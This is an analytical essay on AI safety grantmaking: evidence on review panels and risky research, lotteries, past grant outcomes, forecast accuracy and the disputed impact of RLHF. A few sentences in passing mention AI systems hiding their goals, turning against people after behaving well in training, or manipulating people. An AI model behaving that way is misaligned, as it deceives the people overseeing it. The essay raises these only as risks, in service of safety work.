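The common endpoint, an outcome that researchers measure the same way for every project, is harder to replace. Trials of different diabetes drugs can all measure blood sugar, and trials of drugs for a deadly disease can all count deaths. A new alignment method, a proposed law and a training course have no such measure in common. Drug researchers often begin with a substitute measure too. Qu and colleagues note that early cancer trials often measure how long patients live before the disease gets worse, while later trials measure how long they live overall. The later trials show whether the early measure was a good guide. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a good score on an AI safety test makes a catastrophe less likely.

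Safety funders also have far fewer finished projects to learn from than drug developers do. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, used 406,038 trial records covering more than 21,000 compounds. In 2025, companies completed 4,364 trials and ended 1,002 others early, according to Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026). The failure rates collected in *Need for NAMs* go back to 1963.

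If a safety funder had 50 finished grants of one kind and five had succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. Summers's correction would be even less reliable with so few cases, because it depends on how much the true values vary. If a few grants produce most of the good, the estimate of that variation depends mainly on whether one of them is among the 50. Several funders could pool their records to get a better base rate for outcomes they can observe, such as whether developers adopted a method or a government passed a proposal. They would still have to estimate how much good each adoption or law did.

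## Research funding: evidence that reviewers avoid risky projects

Drug companies tend to overestimate the projects they choose. Critics of scientific research funding say that panels of scientists make the opposite error and underrate proposals with a small chance of a very large result. A funder with that bias could choose better by paying more attention to best cases.

Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, review studies of funders in the United States and Europe and conclude that proposals resembling breakthrough research are at a disadvantage. Nobody can identify a breakthrough in advance, so the studies instead measure novelty, such as a combination of topics that no earlier paper contains, or risk, such as results that vary widely. Franzoni and Veugelers warn that many novel or risky proposals have no real potential for a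 breakthrough.

### How panels treat novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at Harvard Medical School. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150, for a total of 2,130 scores. Evaluators worked alone, did not know who had written the proposals, and scored each one from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on care, patients or research.

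A librarian labelled every proposal with terms from the standard medical index. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's pairs of terms that had never appeared together in a published paper. After adjusting for topic, the author's record and several features of the text, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty came from the most novel proposals.

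The size of this penalty is uncertain. The estimate uses only 689 scores, because the necessary details were available only for applicants from the host university. Without the adjustments, novel proposals scored only about 0.25 points lower than the others. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

Reviewers might be right to give novel projects lower scores. The merits of a very novel idea are hard to judge, so estimates of them are noisy, and the shrinkage formula discounts a high estimate more when it is noisier. Showing that reviewers are making a mistake would require evidence that the novel projects they reject would have done better than the ordinary ones they fund.

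The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, has reviewers score proposals separately before a panel meets to recommend winners. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study by Feliciani and colleagues of ten years of these decisions. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. But after the panel met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same average score and budget in the same call. The average funding rate was 21.4%, so this was a relative reduction of about 7% to 9%.

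This suggests that the penalty arises mostly in the meeting, where members have to agree and an uncontroversial proposal is easier to accept. But the penalty is small. Without it, the panels would have funded another 15 to 20 of every 1,000 novel proposals.

Programmes set up for unusual research show a similar pattern. The European Research Council began with an explicit aim of funding high-risk, high-gain work, yet Veugelers and two colleagues found that applicants with a record of highly novel papers were less likely to win its grants. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants, although those at leading institutions escaped it. In a leading Swiss programme, novel scientists were more likely than others to apply but received lower ratings and had less success, as Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019) found in *Does it pay to do novel science?*

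The scoring form may be part of the problem. Suppose one project has a 5% chance of producing 1,000 units of good and another has a 50% chance of producing 20. Their expected values are 50 and 10. A reviewer who has to give a single impact score from 1 to 6 may mark the first project down because it will probably fail, and the score can't show that its expected value is still five times as high. If reviewers estimated the value of success and its probability separately, the funder could multiply them.

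Averaging reviewers' scores may also hurt novel ideas, because they seldom get high ratings from everyone, according to *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023). Franzoni and Veugelers report that reviewers give a proposal's methods roughly twice as much weight as its potential impact. According to the Brookings Institution (2023), some scientists think the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, is cautious because it demands preliminary findings. Applicants who must show that an idea works before they get money to test it will tend to propose safer ideas.

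### Whether NIH penalises grants that took risks

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines 103,164 funding periods under NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed 45.2% of them. The table compares renewal rates for the riskiest tenth, the safest tenth and the grants in between, after adjusting for differences between researchers, institutions and grants. Its figures are in percentage points.

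| Sign of risk in the grant's papers | Riskiest tenth, compared with the middle | Safest tenth, compared with the middle | Gap between riskiest and safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme results, both hits and flops | −4.4 | +5.1 | 9.5 |
| Later papers cite the work but not its sources | −2.2 | +8.9 | 11.1 |
| Topics new to the researcher | −2.8 | +4.1 | 6.9 |
| Topics that colleagues do not study | −1.3 | +2.7 | 4.0 |

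By every measure, more of the gap comes from the safest grants doing well than from the riskiest doing badly, so NIH seems to have rewarded unusually safe work more than it penalised unusually risky work. It also rewarded novelty about as much as it penalised risk. The Harvard result therefore does not hold everywhere, and a funder checking whether its reviewers are too cautious should measure risk and novelty separately.

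These figures are correlations. Azoulay and Greenblatt infer risk from the papers a grant produced, so a panel that turned down a researcher with several flops may have been reacting to poor results rather than to risk. Some researchers never applied for renewal. But the data leave out every proposal that NIH rejected at the start, which may include the riskiest ones, so the true penalty for risk could be larger.

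Azoulay and Greenblatt also examined whether the penalty is excessive. If a panel demands more of risky projects than of safe ones, the risky projects it accepts should do better on average. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often. For the measure based on hits and flops, this result reversed once they adjusted for the researcher's earlier output.

This is the strongest evidence in these studies that panels make a mistake, but it isn't conclusive. A few highly cited risky projects can raise the average for all risky projects even if the panel holds every project to the same standard. A better test would compare the risky and safe projects that barely won renewal.

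### More hits and more flops

The best-known evidence that funders can encourage bolder research comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American non-profit. It supports its investigators for five years, usually renews that support at least once, and lets them change direction freely. The first review is lenient, and anyone who loses support gets two more years of funding while they look for another source. By contrast, a typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a defined project.

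*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who mostly relied on NIH funding. The comparison gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the institute's appointees. Appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also raised the number of papers that ranked lower in citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment, by 35%.

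Azoulay and colleagues interpret the extra flops as a sign of greater risk-taking. But flops rose slightly less than total output, so they made up about the same share of a scientist's papers as before. The share of papers in the top 1% rose by about 40%. These figures are consistent with greater risk-taking, but also with scientists simply becoming more productive and doing better work.

Selection may explain some of this, since the institute studied each finalist's plans in depth and may have recognised promise that publication records do not show. Its investigators also had generous budgets. Franzoni and Veugelers note that longer grants and not having to show preliminary results could matter too. The comparison cannot separate these causes. Nintil's *hhmi and nih* says the effect is perhaps too large to be true and that a programme for a narrow elite would probably not work as well on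 a larger scale. The comparison is better evidence for giving excellent researchers time and freedom than for choosing projects by their best case.

### Whether bold research pays on average

Reviewers who avoid risky projects might be right about the average value of those projects. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) examined this question using almost 6.5 million abstracts in biomedical chemistry. It sorted papers into those that studied known relationships between chemicals, those that reported a new relationship between known chemicals, and those that introduced a new chemical, which it called "jumps".

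| Type of paper | Average citations | Success rate needed to match a repeat study |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known relationships | 8.38 | – |
| Reports a new relationship | 11.00 | 76% of the repeat study's rate |
| Introduces a new chemical | 12.90 | 65% of the repeat study's rate |

The last column follows from the citation averages. If p is the chance that a project leads to a published paper, a jump earns as many citations in expectation as a repeat study when

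p(jump) × 12.90 = p(repeat) × 8.38

If 80% of repeat studies are published, at least 52% of jumps must be published for jumps to earn as many citations per project attempted. Foster and colleagues think the real figure is lower, which would mean that a scientist who wants the most citations should avoid jumps. They could not check this because their data don't include projects that never led to a paper.

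Their conclusion also depends on citations being a fair measure of value. If a successful jump were worth three times as much as a successful repeat study, rather than about one and a half times, it would need only a third of the repeat study's success rate to match its expected value. Foster and colleagues found that prize-winning scientists introduced new chemicals more often than others, so the largest successes may well be worth more than their citations suggest. But prizes go only to people whose risks succeeded, so the winners may not be typical of scientists who take such risks.

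Changing fields also seems to reduce the impact of a researcher's work. Franzoni and Veugelers cite a 2025 study by Hill and colleagues, which found that impact falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work, and that this penalty has grown over time. AI safety funders often support people moving in from other fields, so the penalty may affect them more than most funders. The move could still be worthwhile if the new field is much more important than the old one.

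Veugelers and two colleagues reported in 2017 that papers combining sources from previously unconnected journals were cited more on average, and their citation counts varied more. These papers also took longer to become highly cited, so a funder who judged them after two or three years would have undervalued them. In another study that Franzoni and Veugelers describe, the most-cited papers were mostly conventional, with a small unusual element. Together, the studies do not support a general rule that bolder research has a higher or lower expected value.

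### Letting one reviewer or manager overrule the rest

If committees cause the problem, a funder could give each reviewer one "golden ticket" per round to overrule the other reviewers. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has done this since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its 2027 budget request.

Golden tickets, which let a single reviewer get a proposal funded, could lead to funding for many proposals that are now rejected. Wang cites data from four sections of a Swiss funding call, where 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line. It is less clear whether these are the right proposals to fund. The published study of Villum's programme asked grantees how they perceived risk but did not compare their results with those of other selection rules. Simulations by Feliciani and colleagues suggest that golden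 tickets could reduce the penalty for novelty, but novel projects are not necessarily better.

Wang's comparison of rejected machine-learning papers, in which a lone enthusiast's choice did about as well as a lottery, also paired papers from the same year that had the same number of reviewers and the same average score. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who considered it good enough to accept. Across 698 pairs, the papers with such a supporter ranked 0.17 percentile points higher in later citations, with a margin of error of almost three points either way. A trial with real tickets could give a different result, because a reviewer with only one ticket might use it more carefully than a score reveals.

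Some agencies let a programme manager decide what to fund. At ARPA-E, an American energy research agency, managers choose without a panel. These managers tend to pick proposals on which reviewers disagree, and Wang cites a study that found no significant loss of short-term performance as a result. Managers can be cautious too. From 1990 to 2006, the National Science Foundation let its staff approve small exploratory grants without outside review. Franzoni and Veugelers report that the programme was very successful at producing transformative research, but that staff routinely spent only a small part of the money available.

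### Lotteries and Austria's 1000 Ideas programme

A partial lottery takes some decisions away from reviewers. The British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand have drawn winners at random from proposals that pass a quality threshold, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). Mesa reports in *Q&A* that the Novo Nordisk Foundation announced a three-year trial of partial randomisation, which it hoped would reduce bias and lead to more innovative research.

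People argue for funding lotteries because panels distinguish poorly between good proposals. Wang describes an analysis of 2,705 Australian applications, of which 620 won funding. With different reviewers, 59% of the winners would sometimes have lost, and only 9% of all applications would have won every time. If the order near the funding line is mostly noise, choosing by lottery there sacrifices little accuracy and gives unusual proposals a fair chance.

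A draw among everything above the threshold can still waste information. If every reviewer prefers one proposal to another and both pass, the funder may reject the better one and pay for the worse. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* treats this as a flaw in the usual design. One solution is to give stronger candidates a better chance in the draw. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados propose a lottery for choosing researchers that maximises the expected score minus a penalty for departing from equal chances. The resulting probability of drawing someone with score s is proportional to

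e^(cs)

where c is larger when the funder cares more about scores and less about variety. Scores run from 0 to 1. With c = 2, someone with the top score has about 7.4 times the chance of someone with the lowest, and with c = 0 everyone has the same chance. The funder still has to choose c, and the formula cannot say how much variety is worth.

Since 2019, the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme has funded risky research and openly accepted that projects may fail. Applications are anonymous. The fund's scientific board first checks that each idea is risky but plausible. An international jury then decides which proposals deserve funding, and a partly random draw determines which of these receive grants. Grants are small, from €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years.

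Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes a 2026 evaluation of the programme by the consulting firm Technopolis. Under the draw, applicants' success depended less on their earlier citations, and more on signs of novelty and interdisciplinary work, than it did for the fund's ordinary grants. The projects' citation results also varied significantly more. About a quarter of the grantees said their project did not achieve its original aims, though many of these projects still produced new methods, collaborations or publishable results.

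Greater variance doesn't show greater value, though Vingre regards the wider spread as a sign that the programme is working. Suppose ten ordinary projects receive 10 citations each, for a total of 100. If nine of ten risky projects received 1 citation each and the tenth received 60, the spread would be much wider but the total would be only 69. If the tenth received 120, the total would be 129. A funder needs to know the average as well as the spread, and estimating the average may take hundreds of projects when results are heavy-tailed.

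The failure rate is also modest for a programme of this kind. In a 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy said it was open to projects with a more than 90% chance of failure. Either the jury avoided the projects least likely to succeed, or researchers with small exploratory grants set aims they could reach within two years. Grantees also judged their own success, which probably lowered the reported failure rate.

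### Which way AI safety funders are likely to err

None of these studies covers AI safety grants. Unlike public panels, AI safety funders expect many grants to fail and do not answer to voters, and at Coefficient Giving very few people need to approve a typical grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt list Open Philanthropy among the private funders that have started initiatives for high-risk research. AI safety funders are therefore less likely than public panels to be too cautious and more likely to be too optimistic.

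The contrast is not complete, because ARM Fund averages its managers' scores and applies a threshold, much as a research panel does. The European Research Council's record also shows that a funder can say it wants risky projects and still pass over unusual applicants. An AI safety fund might do this by welcoming ambitious goals while favouring familiar research agendas and people it already knows. A newcomer with a strange idea could then face the same disadvantage as a young scientist outside a leading institution.

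Familiarity can also lower a proposal's score. In the Harvard experiment, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about 1.1 points between the closest and the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts notice more of a proposal's faults. A grantmaker who has worked on alignment may therefore be harder on a technical alignment project than on a governance project whose weaknesses are less obvious to them.

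A fund could test itself the way Feliciani and colleagues tested Novo Nordisk. It would keep the scores that evaluators gave before any discussion, have someone else label each proposal as novel or conventional, and compare the approval rates of novel and conventional proposals with the same average score. If the penalty for novel proposals were as small as Novo Nordisk's, the fund could correct it by changing a few borderline decisions, which would be a far smaller change than ranking by best case.

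The research on panels also provides little evidence about projects that can do harm, because it mostly measures results in citations, and a paper can't score below zero even if it does harm. If researchers published a method that helped AI systems hide their goals, both the people who used it and the people trying to counter it might cite the paper, and the project would then count as a success.

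## What became of funded AI safety projects

AI safety funders lack records comparable to those for startups, drugs or scientific papers. The closest thing to a success rate is one person's review of one fund. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up the grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in November 2018 and April 2019, when recipients had had at least two years to produce something.

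| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Sempere aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time, so he searched Google and two online forums for each recipient and mostly did not contact anyone. He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Outsiders can check only two of his individual assessments, because he kept the rest private on the grounds that a public verdict of failure might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk.

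Because the group is so small, the six grants with little information could change the success rate considerably. Of the 17 grants with a known result, 11 (65%) did at least as well as expected. The rate would be 48% if the other six all failed and 74% if they all succeeded. Sempere was at first inclined to treat missing information as a sign of failure, but some of the recipients he followed up with had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

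He puts the success rate at 30% to 40%. He found this intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. The rate in the table is higher, at 48% of grants and 41% of the money. Counting the five excluded grants as unsuccessful would lower these figures to 39% and 33%, which may be where his range comes from.

Whatever the exact success rate, it isn't enough to judge whether the fund took the right amount of risk, because it leaves out how large the successes were. A fund with a 40% success rate and successes worth 10 units each produces 4 units per grant on average, while a fund with a 5% success rate and successes worth 200 units each produces 10.

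The success rate also depends on what "expected" means, which nobody wrote down in advance. When a commenter asked whose expectations he meant, Sempere said he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's published rationale or something similarly valuable. A fund could therefore raise its rate by choosing projects with easier goals.

None of the categories records harm, so a project that reached its goal and made the world worse would count as a success. Even for harmless projects, the review mostly measures steps towards a benefit. One of the two published assessments covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But he added that the important question was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some broader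 change, which is hard to measure.

The review's most useful finding for choosing projects is that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. This supports using track records to estimate the chance of success, though Sempere notes that requiring people to prove themselves unpaid before anyone funds them has tradeoffs.

### Whether failures can count in a funder's favour

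One commenter had the opposite reaction to Sempere's and thought that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. Another found it strange to think better of a funder because more of its projects had failed. They worked out that this would make sense only if the projects on offer were a mix of sure things, big winners and duds, and the sure things were worth much less than the average of the other two.

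Suppose a donor thinks a fund is equally likely to be cautious or bold. A cautious fund's grants each have an 80% chance of producing 10 units of value, and a bold fund's have a 10% chance of producing 200. The expected value of a grant is 8 units if the fund is cautious and 20 if it is bold, so the donor expects 14. If the first grant fails, the chance that the fund is bold rises from 50% to 82%, which raises the expected value of the next grant from 14 to about 18.

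This works only because the donor has ruled out the possibility that the fund has bad judgement. If the donor adds a third possibility, as likely as each of the others, that the fund's grants never achieve anything, the donor starts by expecting 9.3 units per grant. One failure leaves that figure unchanged, but five in a row lower it to 7.4 and twenty lower it to 2.2, because a long run of failures is more likely from an incompetent fund than from a bold one.

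The second commenter also doubted that real projects are all-or-nothing. An organisation researching AI governance will probably have many small effects and a few large ones. A donor should expect less of it if it keeps failing and more if it has some successes.

The first commenter worried that a fund might favour projects that look typical or safe and so miss the few that matter most. In an extreme case, its choices could be worse than a lottery, though the commenter thought this implausible for the Long-Term Future Fund. Sempere's categories can't settle the question because, as the same commenter pointed out, they are consistent with a single grant producing 99% of all the impact, possibly one that did less well than hoped.

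### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, which is the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. The game was supposed to explain the problem to the public and to people in science and engineering.

Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, looked for the game almost two years later and found no mention of it online except in the fund's listing. The company had released only one game, a city-building simulator from 2020 that it had since abandoned. Nicolae argued that the money could have saved the lives of 20 to 30 children, and that a game would have added little because popular videos had already explained the problem in 2017.

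The grant's main evaluator replied that the grant was bad in retrospect and that they probably wouldn't make it today. In 2022 the fund had plenty of money and few good projects to spend it on, and the evaluator still considered games a promising way to explain safety ideas. They added that most early software projects produce nothing, and that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of engineering at market rates. Another member of the fund's staff believed that the developer had worked the promised hours.

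This is a reasonable defence of funding projects that may fail, but it combines two kinds of risk. A commenter pointed out that nobody can predict whether a game will become popular, but that someone paid to make a game should usually produce one. Hits-based giving is a good argument for accepting the risk that a game will be unpopular. Funders can often reduce the risk that no game is made by paying in stages, which the fund had not done here. If it had paid $25,000 for a prototype first, it could have kept the other $75,000 when none appeared. The staff member said the fund would probably tie payments to concrete results if it made a similar grant again, but that agreeing on the criteria could double the time needed to evaluate an application.

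The fund's managers also disagreed about how good the best case was. *Universal Paperclips*, a game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips, reached more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One manager knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it, and thought it had almost no traceable long-term effect. The main evaluator knew several people who had learned safety ideas from it and guessed it was worth more than $100,000.

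Suppose Lone Pine Games had a 50% chance of finishing its game, and a finished game had a 5% chance of becoming as popular as *Universal Paperclips*. These probabilities are invented, but together they give the best case a 2.5% chance. If only a popular game would do any good, it had to be worth $4 million to justify the grant, which is 40 times the minimum value the evaluator gave. A similar calculation in 2022 would have shown the evaluator how much the case for the grant depended on the value of a popular game.

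One failed grant is weak evidence about the fund as a whole. Nicolae says that many other grants had similar or worse results, and chose this one partly because it went to a company rather than an individual. Several commenters thought it was cherry-picked. A fair test would need a representative sample. The fund's staff agreed that there should be more public reviews, and said they had commissioned some work of this kind but were unhappy with the results.

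### How well grantmakers forecast

Staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, often write down predictions when they recommend a grant. For example, one predicted with 70% confidence that a group would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that by March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions across all the causes they fund and had scored 743 of them as true or false.

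Prieto measures accuracy with the Brier score. If p is the probability that someone gave an event, and y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is the average of

(p − y)²

Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217 on their forecasts, only somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. A perfect forecaster scores 0.

The score combines two different skills. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution means telling apart the events that will happen from those that won't. About half of the predicted events happened, so the score is approximately

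0.25 + calibration error − resolution

Prieto gives the resolution as 0.037, out of a possible 0.25, so the calibration error must be only about 0.004. The staff knew roughly how uncertain they were, but were not very good at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Ranking projects by expected value requires that second skill, because if all the probabilities are close to 50%, the ranking depends mostly on the best case. Prieto thinks better resolution would take much more time, since staff make most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

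The staff were overconfident about events they considered nearly certain. Events to which they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight of these. Events with an average forecast of 6% happened 12% of the time. Neither result shows whether the staff can recognise a 1% chance of an enormous success, and even a long record might not. If a funder makes 100 independent grants that each have a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that none succeeds. If each grant's true chance is a third of 1%, there is a 72% chance that none succeeds. A funder with no successes after 100 grants therefore couldn't be sure which estimate was right.

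The record may also make the staff look better than they are. They usually scored their own predictions, and could have resolved doubtful cases in their own favour. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, many because staff wait until a grant comes up for renewal. About half of all predictions looked no more than two years ahead, and the examples Prieto gives are about things like hiring, new commitments from companies and experts' opinions. An investigator could forecast these accurately and still be wrong about whether a project makes a catastrophe less likely.

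Forecasts in global health also take time to score. When GiveWell first reviewed its 660 grant forecasts from 2021 to 2023 as a group, it had results for 198 of them.

### Surveys of people who entered the field

Funders also pay for programmes that train people to work on AI safety. These are easier to evaluate than research because funders can see what participants go on to do, if they can find them. MATS is a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) is based on a survey that 72 former fellows answered, 46% of those invited. Of those who answered, 78% were working on alignment.

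People who have left the field may be less likely to reply. If none of the fellows who didn't answer were working on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. A later analysis by cohort, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, finds that between half and more than 80% of those who replied work at AI safety organisations. It also warns of a strong bias towards engaged alumni.

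Even a complete survey would not show how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Coefficient Giving has tried to find out by asking people what influenced their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) describes two surveys, conducted in 2020 and 2023 partly to evaluate the team's own grants. The respondents already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, more than 60% named a specific project that recruits or trains people for the field as one of the most important influences on their choice of career.

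The surveys are good evidence that such projects have mattered to many people in the field. They are much weaker evidence of how often the projects work, because they leave out people who attended a programme and then did something else. If 60 of 100 surveyed researchers credit a training course, its success rate could be 60% or 1%, depending on whether it had 100 participants or 6,000.

### What a list of successes can prove

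Funders' lists of their best grants, such as the one Coefficient Giving publishes, have the same problem. Manifund gives AI safety experts budgets to grant at their own discretion, a practice called regranting. Its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes six early grants or groups of grants that turned out well, and argues that a few such successes are enough to show the programme was worthwhile.

The list covers seven projects that received about $740,000. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 201 projects and $5.1 million, so the list leaves out about 97% of the projects and 85% of the money. It would look the same whether every other project had failed or most had done nearly as well. Manifund also chose the six entries from a ranking that an AI model made in hindsight. The optimizer's curse applies to hindsight as well as to forecasting, because the top few of 201 uncertain scores will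 tend to be too high.

However, Manifund's argument does not require a success rate. If one project did more good than the whole programme cost, and no other project did much harm, the programme was worthwhile even if all the others failed. The argument depends on measuring the value of that one project.

Manifund's main example is Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training. Regrantors gave it $143,000 in 2023, its first funding. In 2026 it merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats these grants like startup investments. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the new money, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6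 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund gives as the cost of all its regranting.

If the share were 10% instead of 20%, the stake would be worth $3.8 million, less than the programme cost. The calculation leaves out dilution, which shrinks early investors' share of a company each time it sells new shares. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself every year. If that share were 20%, three more years of sales would leave early investors with 0.8³, or 51%, of their original share, and the stake would be worth $3.9 million.

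More importantly, the calculation measures money raised, not good done. Coefficient Giving's grant shows that a well-informed funder has high hopes for Resolution, but those hopes are another forecast. The two funders' judgements may not be independent either. The founder of Timaeus says Manifund's public support probably helped the group get money from others.

In Manifund's own earlier review, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) gave Manifund less credit. He thought that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, and that Manifund had mainly helped it start several months sooner. A head start of a few months may be valuable when AI is advancing quickly, but it is worth much less than the whole organisation.

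Richardson also discussed three grants that seemed a poor fit for regranting, which makes the review more informative than a list of successes. One paid for a new test of AI abilities that Richardson feared might speed up AI progress. The three poor fits received $550,000, compared with about $189,000 for the three favourites. A funder that only counted good and bad grants would miss this difference. But Richardson chose all six as examples, mostly by how well they suited the programme, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

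### How many funders publish outcomes

Nobody seems to have counted what share of AI safety funders publish their results. Of the funders discussed here, the blog Astral Codex Ten comes closest to a full account, though most of its grants are for other causes. Its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) covers 73 entries from two rounds of grants that cost about $3 million. It lists recipients who didn't reply, projects that failed or changed direction, and people who returned the money because they couldn't do the work.

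Scott Alexander, who runs the programme, had sometimes thought that a project was a good idea but might get no further than an interesting intermediate result. He found that this doubt was correct in almost every case. He was also disappointed that well-credentialed applicants usually did better than small, unproven startups, although one startup, the prediction market Manifold, was among the greatest successes. This is one person's impression, drawn mostly from recipients' own reports, but it suggests that funders tend to give too little weight to the later steps of a plan, which bears directly on ranking projects by their best case.

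Alexander also made a rough estimate of the programme's total value. Startups that it helped to create were worth about $50 million, and an early investor would typically have owned 5% of them, a stake worth $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants went to startups, so if the charitable grants did equally well, they were worth another $10 million. He calls this a sanity check. Most of the total comes from assuming that the charities did as well as the startups, and a donor would most want to know whether they did.

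The other funders have published less. Prieto gives totals for Open Philanthropy's forecasts without linking them to named grants. Manifund lists every regrant and the reasons for it, but has reviewed only some of them. Sempere assessed 23 of the Long-Term Future Fund's hundreds of grants. Outside evaluators can provide some of the missing information, but not quickly. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) says that Giving What We Can last evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, along with a similar fund run by Longview, another adviser to large donors.

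Published estimates that give a probability for each step are rarer still. Coefficient Giving's calculation for the lead scanner is one, but it concerns global health. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five AI grants totaling more than $1 million and explains clearly what each is for. One gave Apart Research $200,000 to test whether AI models manipulate people, so that the EU AI Office would have usable measurements before it gained new enforcement powers in August 2026. Founders Pledge does not say how likely it thought the grant was to achieve this. If it had given, say, a 60% chance that the office would use the tests by the end of the year, donors could soon check the forecast.

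## AI safety work whose overall effect is disputed

Records of past grants seldom show whether a successful project made the world safer. Four large bodies of work have had visible results: a training method, a grant to OpenAI, tests for dangerous abilities, and campaigns for regulation. Informed people disagree, after lengthy argument, about whether those results were good.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

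Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model using people's ratings of its answers. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second predicts will be rated highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

Christiano did not expect simple versions of RLHF to solve alignment, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system that behaves well in training may turn against them later. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. He hoped that a working version would change their minds. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate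 each other in front of a human judge, also need the same basic components as RLHF. In the best case, RLHF would be the first step towards supervising systems more capable than people.

The first step worked, and it also helped OpenAI turn its language models into a product. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. The critic gave RLHF most of the credit because they saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3.

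Christiano replied that other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as a conversational assistant for ordinary users instead of a tool for developers, and had made it much easier to try, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training a model to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The two then found that they disagreed less than it seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that estimate, and thought the increase might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic considered the $10 billion three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building general AI. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's estimate gives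 three to ten weeks.

Christiano also guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI a few days closer. This estimate covers only his contribution, so it is consistent with the larger estimates for ChatGPT as a whole.

Suppose each extra month of preparation lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Losing one week then adds about 0.02 points to the risk, and losing ten weeks adds about 0.23. The safety research that RLHF made possible has to lower the risk by more than that to be worthwhile. Both sides gave at least a rough figure for the acceleration, but neither gave one for the benefit.

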